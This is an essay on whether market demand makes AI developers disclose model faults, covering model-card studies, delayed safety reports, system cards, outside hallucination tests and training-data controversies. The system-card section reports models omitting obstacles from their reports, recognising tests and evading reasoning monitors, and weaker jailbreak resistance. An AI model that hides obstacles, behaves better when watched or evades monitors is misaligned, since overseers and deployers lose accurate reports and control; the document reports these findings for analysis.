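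The report covers 13 organisations, including Microsoft and Cohere. The group differs partly from the one in the index, though IBM is in both. Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, notes that the report's two researchers reviewed more than 150 documents and split four practices, such as reporting incidents and sharing users' feedback, into 19 activities. They looked at what developers publish about their models' effects after release, which the index covers only thinly. The public now knows more than ever about how people use these models and how the models might affect jobs, but it still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. The leading developers made moderate progress on reporting incidents over the year, and the rest made limited progress.

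Partnership on AI also finds that developers put more effort into collecting feedback about security than about wider safety problems. If a model wrongly adds a drug to a patient's notes, that is not a security incident, and the developer may never hear of it. Bommasani and colleagues found that developers often do not know how people use their models unless deployers tell them, and IBM and Writer both say they do not get this information from the companies that build on their models. A developer in that position cannot tell anyone, even in a private contract, how often errors like the added drug occur in real clinics until its customers report them.

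## Model cards on Hugging Face: do downloads reward candour?

Outsiders cannot check what a developer tells a customer under a private contract. In a public library of models, anyone can read what each developer disclosed and see roughly how many people chose its model. The company Hugging Face runs the largest such library, the Hub, where developers upload models and other people download most of them for free. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted about 2.67 million public models there on 28 February 2026. Most are open-weight models, which people can run on their own machines.

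Each model has a page, and the model card supplies most of its text. At the top of the card, the developer can add labels that software can read, such as the model's task, licence, training datasets and parent model. The developer decides what to write below them. Hugging Face offers a template, but the sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional, as Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. A developer can also upload a model with no card.

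Hugging Face displays each model's recent downloads and likes, and visitors can sort by either. Developers who want an audience therefore have a reason to raise these numbers. If users avoid models whose cards leave out faults, candid cards should attract more downloads.

### Cards in 2022 and since

On 1 October 2022 the Hub held 74,970 models, of which 32,111 (43 per cent) had a card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5 per cent of all downloads. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) used a keyword-matching program to find out which sections each card contained.

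| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The popular models did better on every row, as the market claim predicts. But among the top 100, 54 per cent of the limitations sections described a weakness of the model itself, while 89 per cent contained a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model is not a diagnostic tool. So only about 20 of the 100 most popular models had a card that described such a weakness, compared with roughly one in twenty of all cards.

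The effort of writing a section seems to matter too. Of the 639 cards with a section on environmental impact, 542 had text that a model-building tool had inserted automatically. A limitations section is harder to automate, and its frequency in newer cards fell by about 0.3 percentage points a week, after Liang and colleagues allowed for changes in the types of model.

More models have cards now. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67 per cent of models have one and that the median card is 238 words long. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) reports almost the same share for December 2025, when about 754,000 of 2.3 million models had no card.

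It is harder to tell whether the cards have become more candid. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) used an automated check on about 97,900 models and found documented technical limitations for 16.7 per cent and a safety risk assessment for 9.8 per cent. The first figure is close to the 2022 figure of 17.4 per cent, but the check found no statement of intended use for any model, which cannot be right, so it probably missed some limitations too.

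### An experiment with 42 new cards

Popular models might have fuller cards because users prefer them, or because well-known developers have more staff to write them. Liang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by adding cards to existing models and tracking their downloads.

The researchers chose 42 models from the 5,000 most downloaded. All were created in 2021 or 2022 and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote new cards that averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. They uploaded 26 of the cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. For comparison, they randomly picked 92 models that met the same conditions and left their cards unchanged. They then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after.

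The calculation, known as difference-in-differences, uses this equation:

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂P + β₃(T × P)

Y is a model's weekly downloads divided by its average before the cards were uploaded, so that very popular models don't dominate the result. T is 1 for models that received a card and 0 for the comparison group. P is 1 after the upload and 0 before it. Both groups average 1 before the upload, so β₀ is 1 and β₁ is 0. After the upload, the comparison group's average changes by β₂, and the average for models with new cards changes by β₂ + β₃. The difference, β₃, is the effect of the cards if the two averages would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

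In the first batch, downloads rose 2.2 per cent for the models with new cards and 2.4 per cent for the comparison group. The difference, β₃, was −0.002, or practically zero. In the second batch, downloads of the models with new cards rose 29.0 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 10.6 to 47.5), while the comparison group showed no significant change. Averaged across both batches, weighted by size, downloads of the 42 models with new cards rose about 12 per cent.

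Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads. A holiday should also have reduced downloads in the comparison group, which rose slightly. Chance seems at least as likely an explanation, since a couple of sudden successes can greatly change the average in a batch of 16 models. The researchers call for larger trials.

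Even if the 29 per cent figure were reliable, it would not show that candour increases downloads. The new cards added several kinds of information at once, including instructions, training details and limitations, and any of these could have attracted users. An employee who spends 40 minutes on somebody else's model is also unlikely to discover faults that its developer has not disclosed, so the experiment measured the value of gathering known facts in one place. To test candour, researchers would have to give every model card the same instructions and describe the model's faults in only half of the cards.

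The result raises another problem for the market claim. If 40 minutes of writing really brings in 29 per cent more users, the developers of these popular models had been missing an easy way to attract them. They may not have known this, or they may not have cared enough about extra downloads of a free model to spend 40 minutes writing.

### Popular models have longer cards, though not more candid ones

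Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on the Hub in January 2026. All but two had a card. Three-quarters had a safety field, and about a fifth had a policy on acceptable uses. The researchers also counted words related to risk, using categories from an American government framework, and compared the counts with downloads. Downloads explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in these counts (R² below 0.01).

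The developer's identity predicted the count much better. Cards from Meta and Google contained many risk-related words, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. *ES-Trace* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 26 cards for models that write code. It scored the cards on 20 questions about ethical sourcing, covering topics such as labour and data governance. The cards got zero on 55 per cent of the items, and scores varied by model family. Chae and colleagues conclude that disclosure about governance is not "demand-driven" and depends on each developer's choices.

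Wu and colleagues' findings seem at first to contradict this. They studied 66,909 models that were at least six months old and had at least two likes, and compared the most-downloaded tenth with the bottom 80 per cent. The popular models' cards had a median of 451 words, against 234 for the others. If one card were picked at random from each group, the popular model's card would be longer about 65 per cent of the time. Popular models' cards also had more code examples and more links to research papers and GitHub code. Of the 26 features used in a statistical model to tell popular models from unpopular ones, card length was the most useful.

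Both findings can be true, because the studies counted different things. Most of the features that Wu and colleagues found more often in popular cards help a programmer run a model, or trace and cite the work behind it. The two groups differed little in whether their labels named a training dataset or reported test results. A programmer who tries example code finds out within minutes whether it works, and can move on to another model if it doesn't. A missing error rate causes no visible trouble at that stage, and the programmer may never trace any later trouble to the card.

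Users' requests fit this explanation. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, classified 662 discussion threads about 38 busy models on the Hub. Permission to download a restricted model came up in 85 threads, calling the model from code in 61, deployment in 60 and documentation in 43. Training data came up in seven, and bias and fairness in two. Users did complain about faults they had met, with 53 threads on disappointing output and 22 on garbled or otherwise abnormal output, but they seldom asked beforehand which faults to expect.

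Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, also found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. Over the same years, downloads shifted from small text classifiers towards large models that generate text and images. Users may have preferred disclosed data, other things being equal, but they evidently did not insist on it.

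This evidence does not prove that candour goes unrewarded. Chae and colleagues counted keywords, so a vague warning that a model "may generate harmful content" can score as well as a measured failure rate. They also looked only at very popular models, so they could have missed a difference between those and less popular ones. Wu and colleagues compared popular models with unpopular ones, but none of their 31 features recorded whether a card admitted faults. They found text on intended use, limitations or risks in 12 of the 18 cards they read for popular models, but did not check cards for unpopular models.

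Both studies are also correlational. A famous company may attract downloads by its name and also have staff to write long cards. A model may become popular first and get a better card later, after users ask questions.

Downloads are a poor substitute for sales. Longpre and colleagues point out that one widely used program downloads OPT-125M, an old Meta model that hardly anyone uses, during routine software tests. Because downloads are free, people can also try five models and discard four, and the Hub counts all five. A defender of the market claim can fairly say that users who pay nothing were never likely to discipline developers, and that a hospital signing a contract would ask harder questions. But companies do build products on these free models, and they need to know about faults as much as companies that pay.

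### What developers say about the gaps

Recent cards cover technical matters well. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, analysed 100 cards from the Hub and found the model's architecture, computing needs and some evaluation figures in over 90 per cent of them. About 65 per cent mentioned safety evaluation and about 60 per cent uses to avoid, but the safety material was often superficial. Only about 20 per cent covered interpretability (how the model arrives at its outputs). These shares are much higher than those of 2022, but they do not establish an improvement, because a sample of 100 cards is not comparable with a count of every card on the Hub.

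The same 100 cards used 947 different section headings, including 97 for usage information. This makes omissions hard to notice, because a deployer comparing ten models has to read every card in full to find out which ones leave out failure rates.

In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) closely read five cards that earlier researchers had praised, including one for OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, and five from models then trending on the Hub. All ten described the quality of the training or evaluation. Four of the praised cards assessed the risks of using the model, and four gave advice on reducing them. Two of the trending cards assessed risks, and none gave such advice. Ten cards are far too few to settle anything, but they are a reason not to treat popularity as a sign of good documentation.

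Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Uncertainties*, asked 17 developers of generative models how they decide what to write. Some had put effort into the sections on bias and limitations but got little response. One academic developer had never received a comment on his. Another, whose team had tried to provoke harmful answers from its model, said that users approved of the section but "don't find it necessary".

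Others saw no reason to advertise faults. "Why would anyone want to share their weaknesses?" one asked. A developer at a start-up believed tests for bias and hallucination (made-up statements presented as fact) already existed, but his company put its efficiency figures first because they were easier to market. He evidently did not expect users to assume the worst, and the download studies suggest he was right.

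Some model cards have gaps because the developers lack the evidence to fill them. One developer tested his model for bias by gender, race and age because a standard test was easy to add and competitors had already used it. He did not measure hallucination, partly because he rarely saw other companies report it. This is Ronald Dye's case of sellers without evidence, except that developers also follow one another in what they leave unmeasured. As long as no rival publishes a hallucination rate, deployers won't be suspicious of a card that omits it.

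The developers also worried about outside readers. One had copyrighted material in his training data and feared legal trouble if he distributed it. Tang and colleagues found that developers in this position may give a dataset's size but withhold details that could reveal a violation. Another developer thought that releasing a dataset would help competitors build the same product. A third developer's team pasted the same disclaimer into every card to avoid liability. Such a disclaimer takes little effort to add, but deployers can't learn from it which errors to guard against.

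Developers whose cards contained detailed risk assessments often had specialist help. In one company, an ethics team approached the developers and helped write the section on bias and risks, the only part of the card the developers did not write on their own. An academic group covered underrepresented languages because its members cared about them. In these cases, employers and colleagues seem to have influenced the cards more than downloads did.

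The interviews contain one good piece of evidence for the market claim. The start-up developer said his company evaluates a model much more extensively when building it for a particular customer, to show that it performs well in the uses that customer considers critical. For its open models, the company reports standard benchmarks and advises users to check the quality themselves. So paying customers can obtain tests that users of free models do not get. But the company runs those tests to show that the model works, and he did not say whether it also tells customers about failures. The 17 developers had all volunteered to talk about documentation, so they probably take it more seriously than most.

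### Parent models and synthetic data

Even a long card may leave out where a model came from. Developers often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further. They may also train on synthetic data, meaning text or images that another model generated, or teach a small model to imitate a larger one's answers. Chae and colleagues find that developers rarely disclose these influences in a standard form, and call this a "hidden heritage" problem.

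The labels at the top of a card include a field for the parent model. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that, of 1.92 million models, 29.6 per cent had this field filled in and 7.1 per cent had their training datasets named in the labels. Some models with an empty field have no parent, and others may have theirs named in the text of the card. A deployer can't tell from the empty field whether either is true or the developer is hiding the parent.

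The gap has practical consequences. Suppose a company that makes software for clinics runs two models from different developers and flags any note on which they disagree. If both developers trained on the outputs of the same third model, their models may make the same mistakes and agree on a wrong dose. The company would wrongly think it had an independent check.

Even if deployers know which parent model a version was fine-tuned from, they can't assume it is as safe as the parent, because further training can undo the parent's safety work. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which certain fine-tuned versions were 21 times as likely as their parent models to produce toxic content. A developer that copies the parent's test results into a new model card may therefore mislead deployers without meaning to.

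Some developers could not disclose their model's full heritage even if they wanted to. In one model card that Tang and colleagues reproduce with the names removed, the developers admit that they knew too little about the model they had built on to say which limitations theirs had inherited. Publishing a model's weights does not guarantee that this information is available. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek all publish weights, yet each scored 32 or lower in the transparency index.

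Longpre and colleagues describe a growing layer of intermediaries that compress or adapt other developers' models. One of them, lmstudio-community, received 16.4 per cent of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, compared with 9.6 per cent for DeepSeek's own uploads. A user who downloads a repackaged model may read only the intermediary's card, and the intermediary may know no more than the original developer published.

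Open weights give deployers a partial substitute for disclosure. The clinic software company can run a model on its own recordings as often as it likes, without asking permission, and count the dropped negations. But the company can't learn from these tests what data the model was trained on or which models generated that data, and the tests will miss errors that occur mainly with speakers who aren't in the recordings.

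## Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models launched before their safety documents

A company that uses a hosted model can test it too, but only once the developer opens access, and it sees the results of the developer's earlier tests only if the developer publishes them. Large developers often do so in a system card, a long safety and testing report that accompanies a major model. If market demand makes developers disclose this information, it should do so at launch, when buyers are comparing the new model with its rivals and a developer that has already run its tests can publish the results for little more than the cost of writing them up.

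### Google's three weeks without a card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and announced that it "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins". Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) noted in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had still not published a safety report. The dates below come from their coverage for the business magazine Fortune and from *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by PauseAI, an activist group that openly opposes fast AI development.

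| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the model as "experimental", free for anyone to use |
| 2 April | Google tells Fortune that a safety report and model cards are "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | Google's head of product for Gemini tells the news site TechCrunch that there is no card because the release is experimental |
| 9 April | Fortune reports that Google will not say whether government institutes tested the model |
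| 16 April | Google publishes a six-page card for what it now calls a preview; the card does not mention outside testing |
| 28 April | Google adds a mention of outside testers, without naming them |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer report |
| 29 August | Fortune reports that 60 UK parliamentarians have signed a letter of protest |

Google's explanation is partly convincing. A hospital chain would be unlikely to run patient records through a model labelled experimental, and a buyer that takes three months to sign a contract loses little if the model card arrives in week four. But Google let anyone use this version and advertised its benchmark scores, so a small company that builds on new models in their first week had the scores but not the information about the model's limitations.

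Lack of evidence does not explain the delay very well. Google's spokesperson said the company had tested the model internally before releasing it, so it presumably had something to publish. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank. He thought Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have decided to hold back the results until all its users had the model. A deployer could not tell which, much as buyers in Ronald Dye's case cannot tell whether a silent seller lacks evidence.

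Bankston also called the six-page card "meager". It lacked, for example, details of red-teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into giving dangerous answers such as instructions for a bioweapon. Google said it would publish a fuller safety report once per model family. This may matter more to deployers than the three-week delay, because versions fine-tuned for jobs such as coding may be less safe than their parent model, and Google might not publish separate results for them.

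Critics were angry mostly about promises Google had made. In July 2023 Google and other developers told the White House that they would publish a report on every major release more powerful than the state of the art. Each report was to include "significant limitations in performance that have implications for the domains of appropriate use", which is close to what a deployer would ask for. The companies accepted a similar G7 code of conduct that October. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to be open about how they assess risks and to explain what part governments and other outsiders play. They could withhold details that would increase risk or give away too much commercially sensitive information. All three pledges were voluntary. Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had gone back on its commitments.

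### GPT-4.1 and Llama 4

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, at first only through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software call a model. Its first customers were therefore programmers and deployers, and OpenAI published no safety report for them. According to Kahn and Nolan, OpenAI's reason was that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", meaning not among the most capable, because OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks.

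That makes sense if a safety report is meant to warn the world about dangers that no earlier model posed, but it makes much less sense for a deployer. A clinic whose software runs on GPT-4.1 needs to know what GPT-4.1 gets wrong, even if OpenAI also offers a more capable model. The safety report for the older GPT-4o was not a full substitute, since OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o.

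OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in the same week as GPT-4.1, but published a safety report only for o3 and o4-mini. If deployers' demand decided which models got a report, GPT-4.1 should have been among the first, because it was available only to people building software. OpenAI instead limited its reports to frontier models, roughly as the White House pledge had.

Meta did publish a card for its Llama 4 model, but Kahn and Nolan describe it as similar in length and detail to Google's, and safety researchers criticised it too. Meta also entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. This version was tuned for conversation and was not the one Meta offered for download. Meta's announcement described it as an experimental chat version, but a deployer who looked only at the ranking would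 have assumed the score belonged to the downloadable model. LMArena later ranked the downloadable version far lower.

### Who put pressure on the developers

There is no public evidence that Google, OpenAI or Meta lost a sale, or had one delayed, by launching models before their safety documents. Fortune's articles and PauseAI's timeline mention no customer that cancelled or postponed an order or asked for the missing model card. This proves little, because purchasing departments rarely announce what they decided against, and Fortune's reporters quoted governance experts, not buyers. Usage figures might not settle the question either. Google had relabelled Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview by the time its model card came out, so a rise in use after 16 April could have come from the new label.

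One plausible reason customers didn't protest is that the missing results wouldn't have changed what they bought. A company that makes transcription software has no obvious use for a test of bioweapon instructions. If so, demand won't make developers publish that kind of result. But customers could have used the limitations on appropriate use, which Google hadn't published in a card either.

The dates fit pressure from the press better than market demand. Google was answering Fortune's questions by 2 April and TechCrunch's on 3 April, and it published the card within two weeks. The line about outside testers appeared 12 days after the card, which gave critics time to object. But Google had called the documents "forthcoming" on 2 April, so journalists may have affected their timing and content more than whether Google published them.

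The parliamentarians wrote in August, so they cannot have prompted the card or the June report. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they asked Google to count a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it, to publish safety results on a set timetable, and to name the outside testers. Google replied that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was among the testers of Gemini 2.5. It had declined to answer that question in April. Legislators and a reporter therefore got one more fact from Google five months after launch, but that fact would not help a clinic much.

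The pledges probably mattered more than any single critic. They gave journalists and legislators a written standard to hold Google to, and without one a late model card would have drawn much less attention. They were also promises to governments. Nothing in the episode suggests that concern about customers affected when Google decided to publish.

### Unfavourable results in the 2026 system cards

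OpenAI's conduct in late 2026 is harder to reconcile with scepticism about voluntary disclosure. The company launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has the same date. The launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, includes the unflattering finding that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI adds that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

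Deployers can guard against this known failure mode. Suppose a clinic's software uses the model to summarise a patient's history, and a letter from the cardiologist fails to load. The model might write a fluent summary that doesn't mention the letter, and the doctor would have no reason to look for it. A software company that knows about the weakness can add a few lines of code to check that every file has loaded. If the instructions that help are built into Codex, the company will probably also have to write its own.

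OpenAI reported other bad news too. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the card's highlights in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, an AI newsletter post. Both models had become less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), and OpenAI changed which high-risk requests they refuse. Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The signs of recognition matter to deployers because if a model behaves better when it is being tested, its results will overstate how well it behaves in use. Mowshowitz considers the models rather badly aligned with what people want, but praises OpenAI for reporting the weaker jailbreak resistance plainly.

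Customers may be part of the reason for this candour, but they were not the only audience. California now has a reporting law. Fortune (2026) says a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking that law with an earlier model, which OpenAI disputes.

The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, suggests which readers OpenAI has in mind. About 28 pages cover how well people can monitor the model and about 23 cover its alignment, while health gets two pages and hallucination about one. Page counts are a crude measure, and the alignment pages include some tests that deployers would want, such as tests of what the model does when its search tool is broken. But a clinic would still find much less written for it than a safety researcher would.

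OpenAI also says in its summary of the same card that, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That would help a deployer choose between the two models, but it doesn't give a failure rate for the deployer's own work.

Figures published on launch day can also be wrong. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the launch page for GPT-6 Astra and found that OpenAI had changed five of the scores within hours. The model's listed hallucination rate went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent, and its predecessor's from 12.2 to 9.4. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate and users could compare them properly. On 22 September it also corrected the card's results on HealthBench, a test of how models answer health questions, because it had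 configured the earlier run wrongly. It recorded the correction in a public change log, but a company that chose the model for a clinic in mid-September based on those results would have relied on numbers that OpenAI later withdrew.

Demand has a clearer effect on faults that users notice. In announcing GPT-6.2, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had more work to do on "making the models nice to work with" and would prioritize this in later releases. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that feedback on Astra was mostly negative, and he thinks the model is very clever but poor at working out what the user wants. Users soon notice this sort of fault, as they do broken example code on Hugging Face, but they may never discover an obstacle that the model left out of its report. Demand therefore explains Altman's remark better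 than it explains OpenAI's admission about obstacles.

### An outside tester's figures on guessing

Outsiders can sometimes measure model behavior that a developer doesn't disclose. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares models from many developers, built a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics to measure how often models make things up. Its premise was that most tests reward right answers without penalizing wrong ones. A model that always guesses will then score at least as well as one that admits ignorance, so developers have a reason to train models to guess.

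Artificial Analysis' "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guessed, instead of admitting that it didn't know, on the questions it failed to answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the rate at 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. In October the firm had measured 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, and 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort.

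Differences of this size matter to a buyer. Suppose two models each answer 50 out of 100 hard questions correctly, so that an ordinary test gives both a score of 50. If one guesses on 59 per cent of the rest, it gives about 30 wrong answers. If the other guesses on 11 per cent, it gives five or six wrong answers and answers "I don't know" to the remaining 44 or so.

Outside figures also help buyers interpret a developer's own. OpenAI's launch page gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 2 per cent, while Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 51 per cent. Both found a large improvement on the previous model, which had scored 9.4 per cent on OpenAI's measure and 92 per cent on the other. Both figures may be right, because they evidently measure different things. A buyer who saw only the 2 per cent might have thought OpenAI had nearly solved the problem, while one who saw only the 51 per cent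 might have ruled the model out.

Artificial Analysis's results partly support what OpenAI reported about omissions. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software code because it more often left key facts out of its answers. Leaving out a fact is somewhat different from hiding an obstacle, but together the two findings give deployers good reason to check Sol's work for gaps. Artificial Analysis published its results the day the models came out, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro users in 2025 waited three weeks for a six-page document from Google.

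Some outside tests resemble actual work more closely. Artificial Analysis (2026) also reports scores on GDP.pdf, a Surge AI test in which models work through 100 professional documents with tables, charts and footnotes. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion that experts set for the task. GPT-6 Astra came first with 33.2 per cent, so even the best model failed at least one criterion in about two thirds of the tasks. An insurer that wants a model to read claims files would learn more from this score than from one on general knowledge.

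This supports the market claim better than anything Google or OpenAI did in 2025. Buyers want to compare models, and a private firm measures what developers leave out, although no law requires it to. But the arrangement depends on the tester's independence. Artificial Analysis recently launched a new test of office work with Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, and it also ranks Google's models against their rivals. That doesn't show bias, but buyers have to trust that the firm would publish a result its partner disliked.

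Independent testers also depend on developers to supply the models they test. LMArena's voters could judge only the version of Llama 4 that Meta had entered. Independent tests, like a deployer's own, cannot show what a model was trained on.

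## Training data: legal protection in place of a list of sources

A deployer may be held responsible for training data it has never seen. If a model reproduces a passage from a novel and a company prints it in a brochure, the novelist can sue the company, even if nobody there knew the novel was in the training set. Data collected from the web can also include test questions, images that are illegal to possess, or private records that a clinic would not want repeated to a stranger. Yet most developers in the transparency index disclose little about what their training data contains.

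Outsiders made two of the best-known discoveries about such data. One group searched a public dataset, and the other sued.

### Abuse images in a public dataset

In 2022 the non-profit organisation LAION published LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to pictures on the web, with captions. Stability AI funded its development, according to the technology news site 404 Media. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-5B.

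*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, December 2023) reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group. His team used tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA to compare digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images, without looking at the pictures themselves. The group's own summary, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, gives the number of known images as "hundreds". SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) puts it at more than 1,000 and adds that the team checked only part of the dataset.

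The model card for Stable Diffusion 1.4, from August 2022, named the LAION data, warned that it contained adult material, and advised against using the model in products without further safety measures. Few developers tell customers as much today. But the card did not mention child abuse material. 404 Media found that LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility that the data contained some, but a deployer would have had to read LAION's public chat server to learn this. The leaders therefore knew of the risk, though not necessarily of any particular image.

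A small deployer could hardly have run the check itself, because it would have had to process billions of links and might have downloaded images that it is a crime to possess. A well-funded developer could have arranged the check with a child protection organisation, but apparently none had done so for the whole dataset. This is close to Ronald Dye's case in which sellers have no evidence to disclose. Buyers never asked for evidence, which gave developers no reason to get it.

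The failure to check harmed the children in the pictures most, but it also harmed deployers. Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford urged anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or get help cleaning it, and asked platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion. A company whose product used that version had to consider replacing its model because of a fault nobody had told it about.

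Thiel's team at Stanford could do this work only because LAION had published its list. If a developer had collected the same pictures privately, the team would have had nothing to search, and the developer would have avoided the bad publicity. Disclosing the list to customers under a confidentiality clause wouldn't have helped much, since they couldn't have passed it to anyone able to check it. A public list of sources can therefore protect deployers who never read it, but the developer that publishes one takes a risk that more secretive rivals avoid.

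### Seven million pirated books

Anthropic did not publish a list of the books it had collected. Details became public through Bartz v. Anthropic, a lawsuit three authors filed in August 2024 accusing the company of piracy. According to the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded a collection of 196,640 books in early 2021 that he knew were pirated. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis, a pirate site, and in July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million from another. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of acquiring books lawfully.

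Anthropic later became wary of training on pirated books "for legal reasons", but it kept the files. In 2024 it began buying and scanning millions of printed books.

Senior people at Anthropic therefore knew about the pirated books two years before Claude's public release in March 2023. Customers could have read the accusation in the authors' complaint in August 2024, and the confirmed details in June 2025. By then users and corporate clients were paying more than a billion dollars a year for Claude. Anthropic may have told some of them privately, though nothing in the order suggests it.

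A customer who read all 32 pages of the order would still not have learned which books went into which model. Anthropic had given the authors suing it a spreadsheet showing the mix of data behind various models, but took it back in April 2025, and the two sides were still arguing over it when Judge William Alsup ruled. Alsup wrote that "all deficiencies must be held against Anthropic". Unraveling requires buyers to treat silence the same way. Alsup could count a missing document against Anthropic because the company had the burden of proving its defence, but a buyer who rules out every silent developer may have almost nobody left to buy from.

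Alsup found that training Claude on the books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, an exception in American copyright law, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to settle in August 2025, before a trial. In its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated 20 July, the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved a payment of $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works. Writer Beware, a blog for authors, reports in *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) that three appeals followed, two from law firms seeking a share of the fees, and that Anthropic will pay in instalments until September 2027.

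Anthropic paid the settlement, and the authors sued none of its customers. They did not allege that Claude had given anyone an infringing copy of their books. So a deployer that never asked about the books has lost nothing in this case, which may be one reason so few deployers ask. Deployers still face some risk, because the authors gave up only their claims about past copying and training. They kept any claims about what Claude produces, and a deployer that publishes Claude's output is more exposed to those.

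The lawsuit also informed buyers slowly and only in part. Lawyers on both sides had seen a great deal of evidence by the time the case settled, but some filings stayed under seal until January 2026, and the settlement avoided a trial that might have made more of the evidence public.

### What business buyers got

Google already promised to cover claims that its services infringed someone's intellectual property, but many Google Cloud customers wanted "explicit clarification" about the training data. They got it within a few months. In October 2023, two Google executives told them in *Shared fate* (Suggs and Venables, 2023) that "regardless of the training data underlying all our services, Google indemnifies you". Customers had probably wanted to know whether the promise covered training data, and the letter confirmed that it did, but it did not describe the data.

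Microsoft likewise cited customers' concerns when it extended its copyright protection to companies using OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. Anthropic followed near the end of 2023. The law firm Proskauer then counted seven providers offering such protection, including Anthropic, OpenAI, IBM and Adobe, though generally not for free versions.

The table summarises four of these promises. Its sources are Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*; OpenAI's *Service terms* of 13 November 2026 and the May 2025 version of its services agreement; Google Cloud's current list of covered services; and Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*.

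| Seller | Claims over training data | Claims over outputs | Some of the cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes, for paid use | yes, for paid use | claims that arise from the customer's changes or data; some patent and trademark claims |
| OpenAI | any claim that the service infringes, with no separate mention of training data | yes | beta services; outputs the customer changed; safety features the customer ignored |
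| Google | yes | yes, for listed services | deliberate infringement; models not yet generally available |
| Microsoft, for OpenAI models on Azure | not part of this commitment | yes | early previews; customers without the required filters and tests |

These promises sensibly put the cost on a company that chose the data or can bargain with the one that did, since a deployer can't control the data. They also come with the standard terms, so a two-person company that makes transcription software gets the same promise from Google as a bank does, whereas only the bank could hope to negotiate a private look at the training data. No statute required them. If buyers mainly wanted protection from copyright claims, the market served them fairly well.

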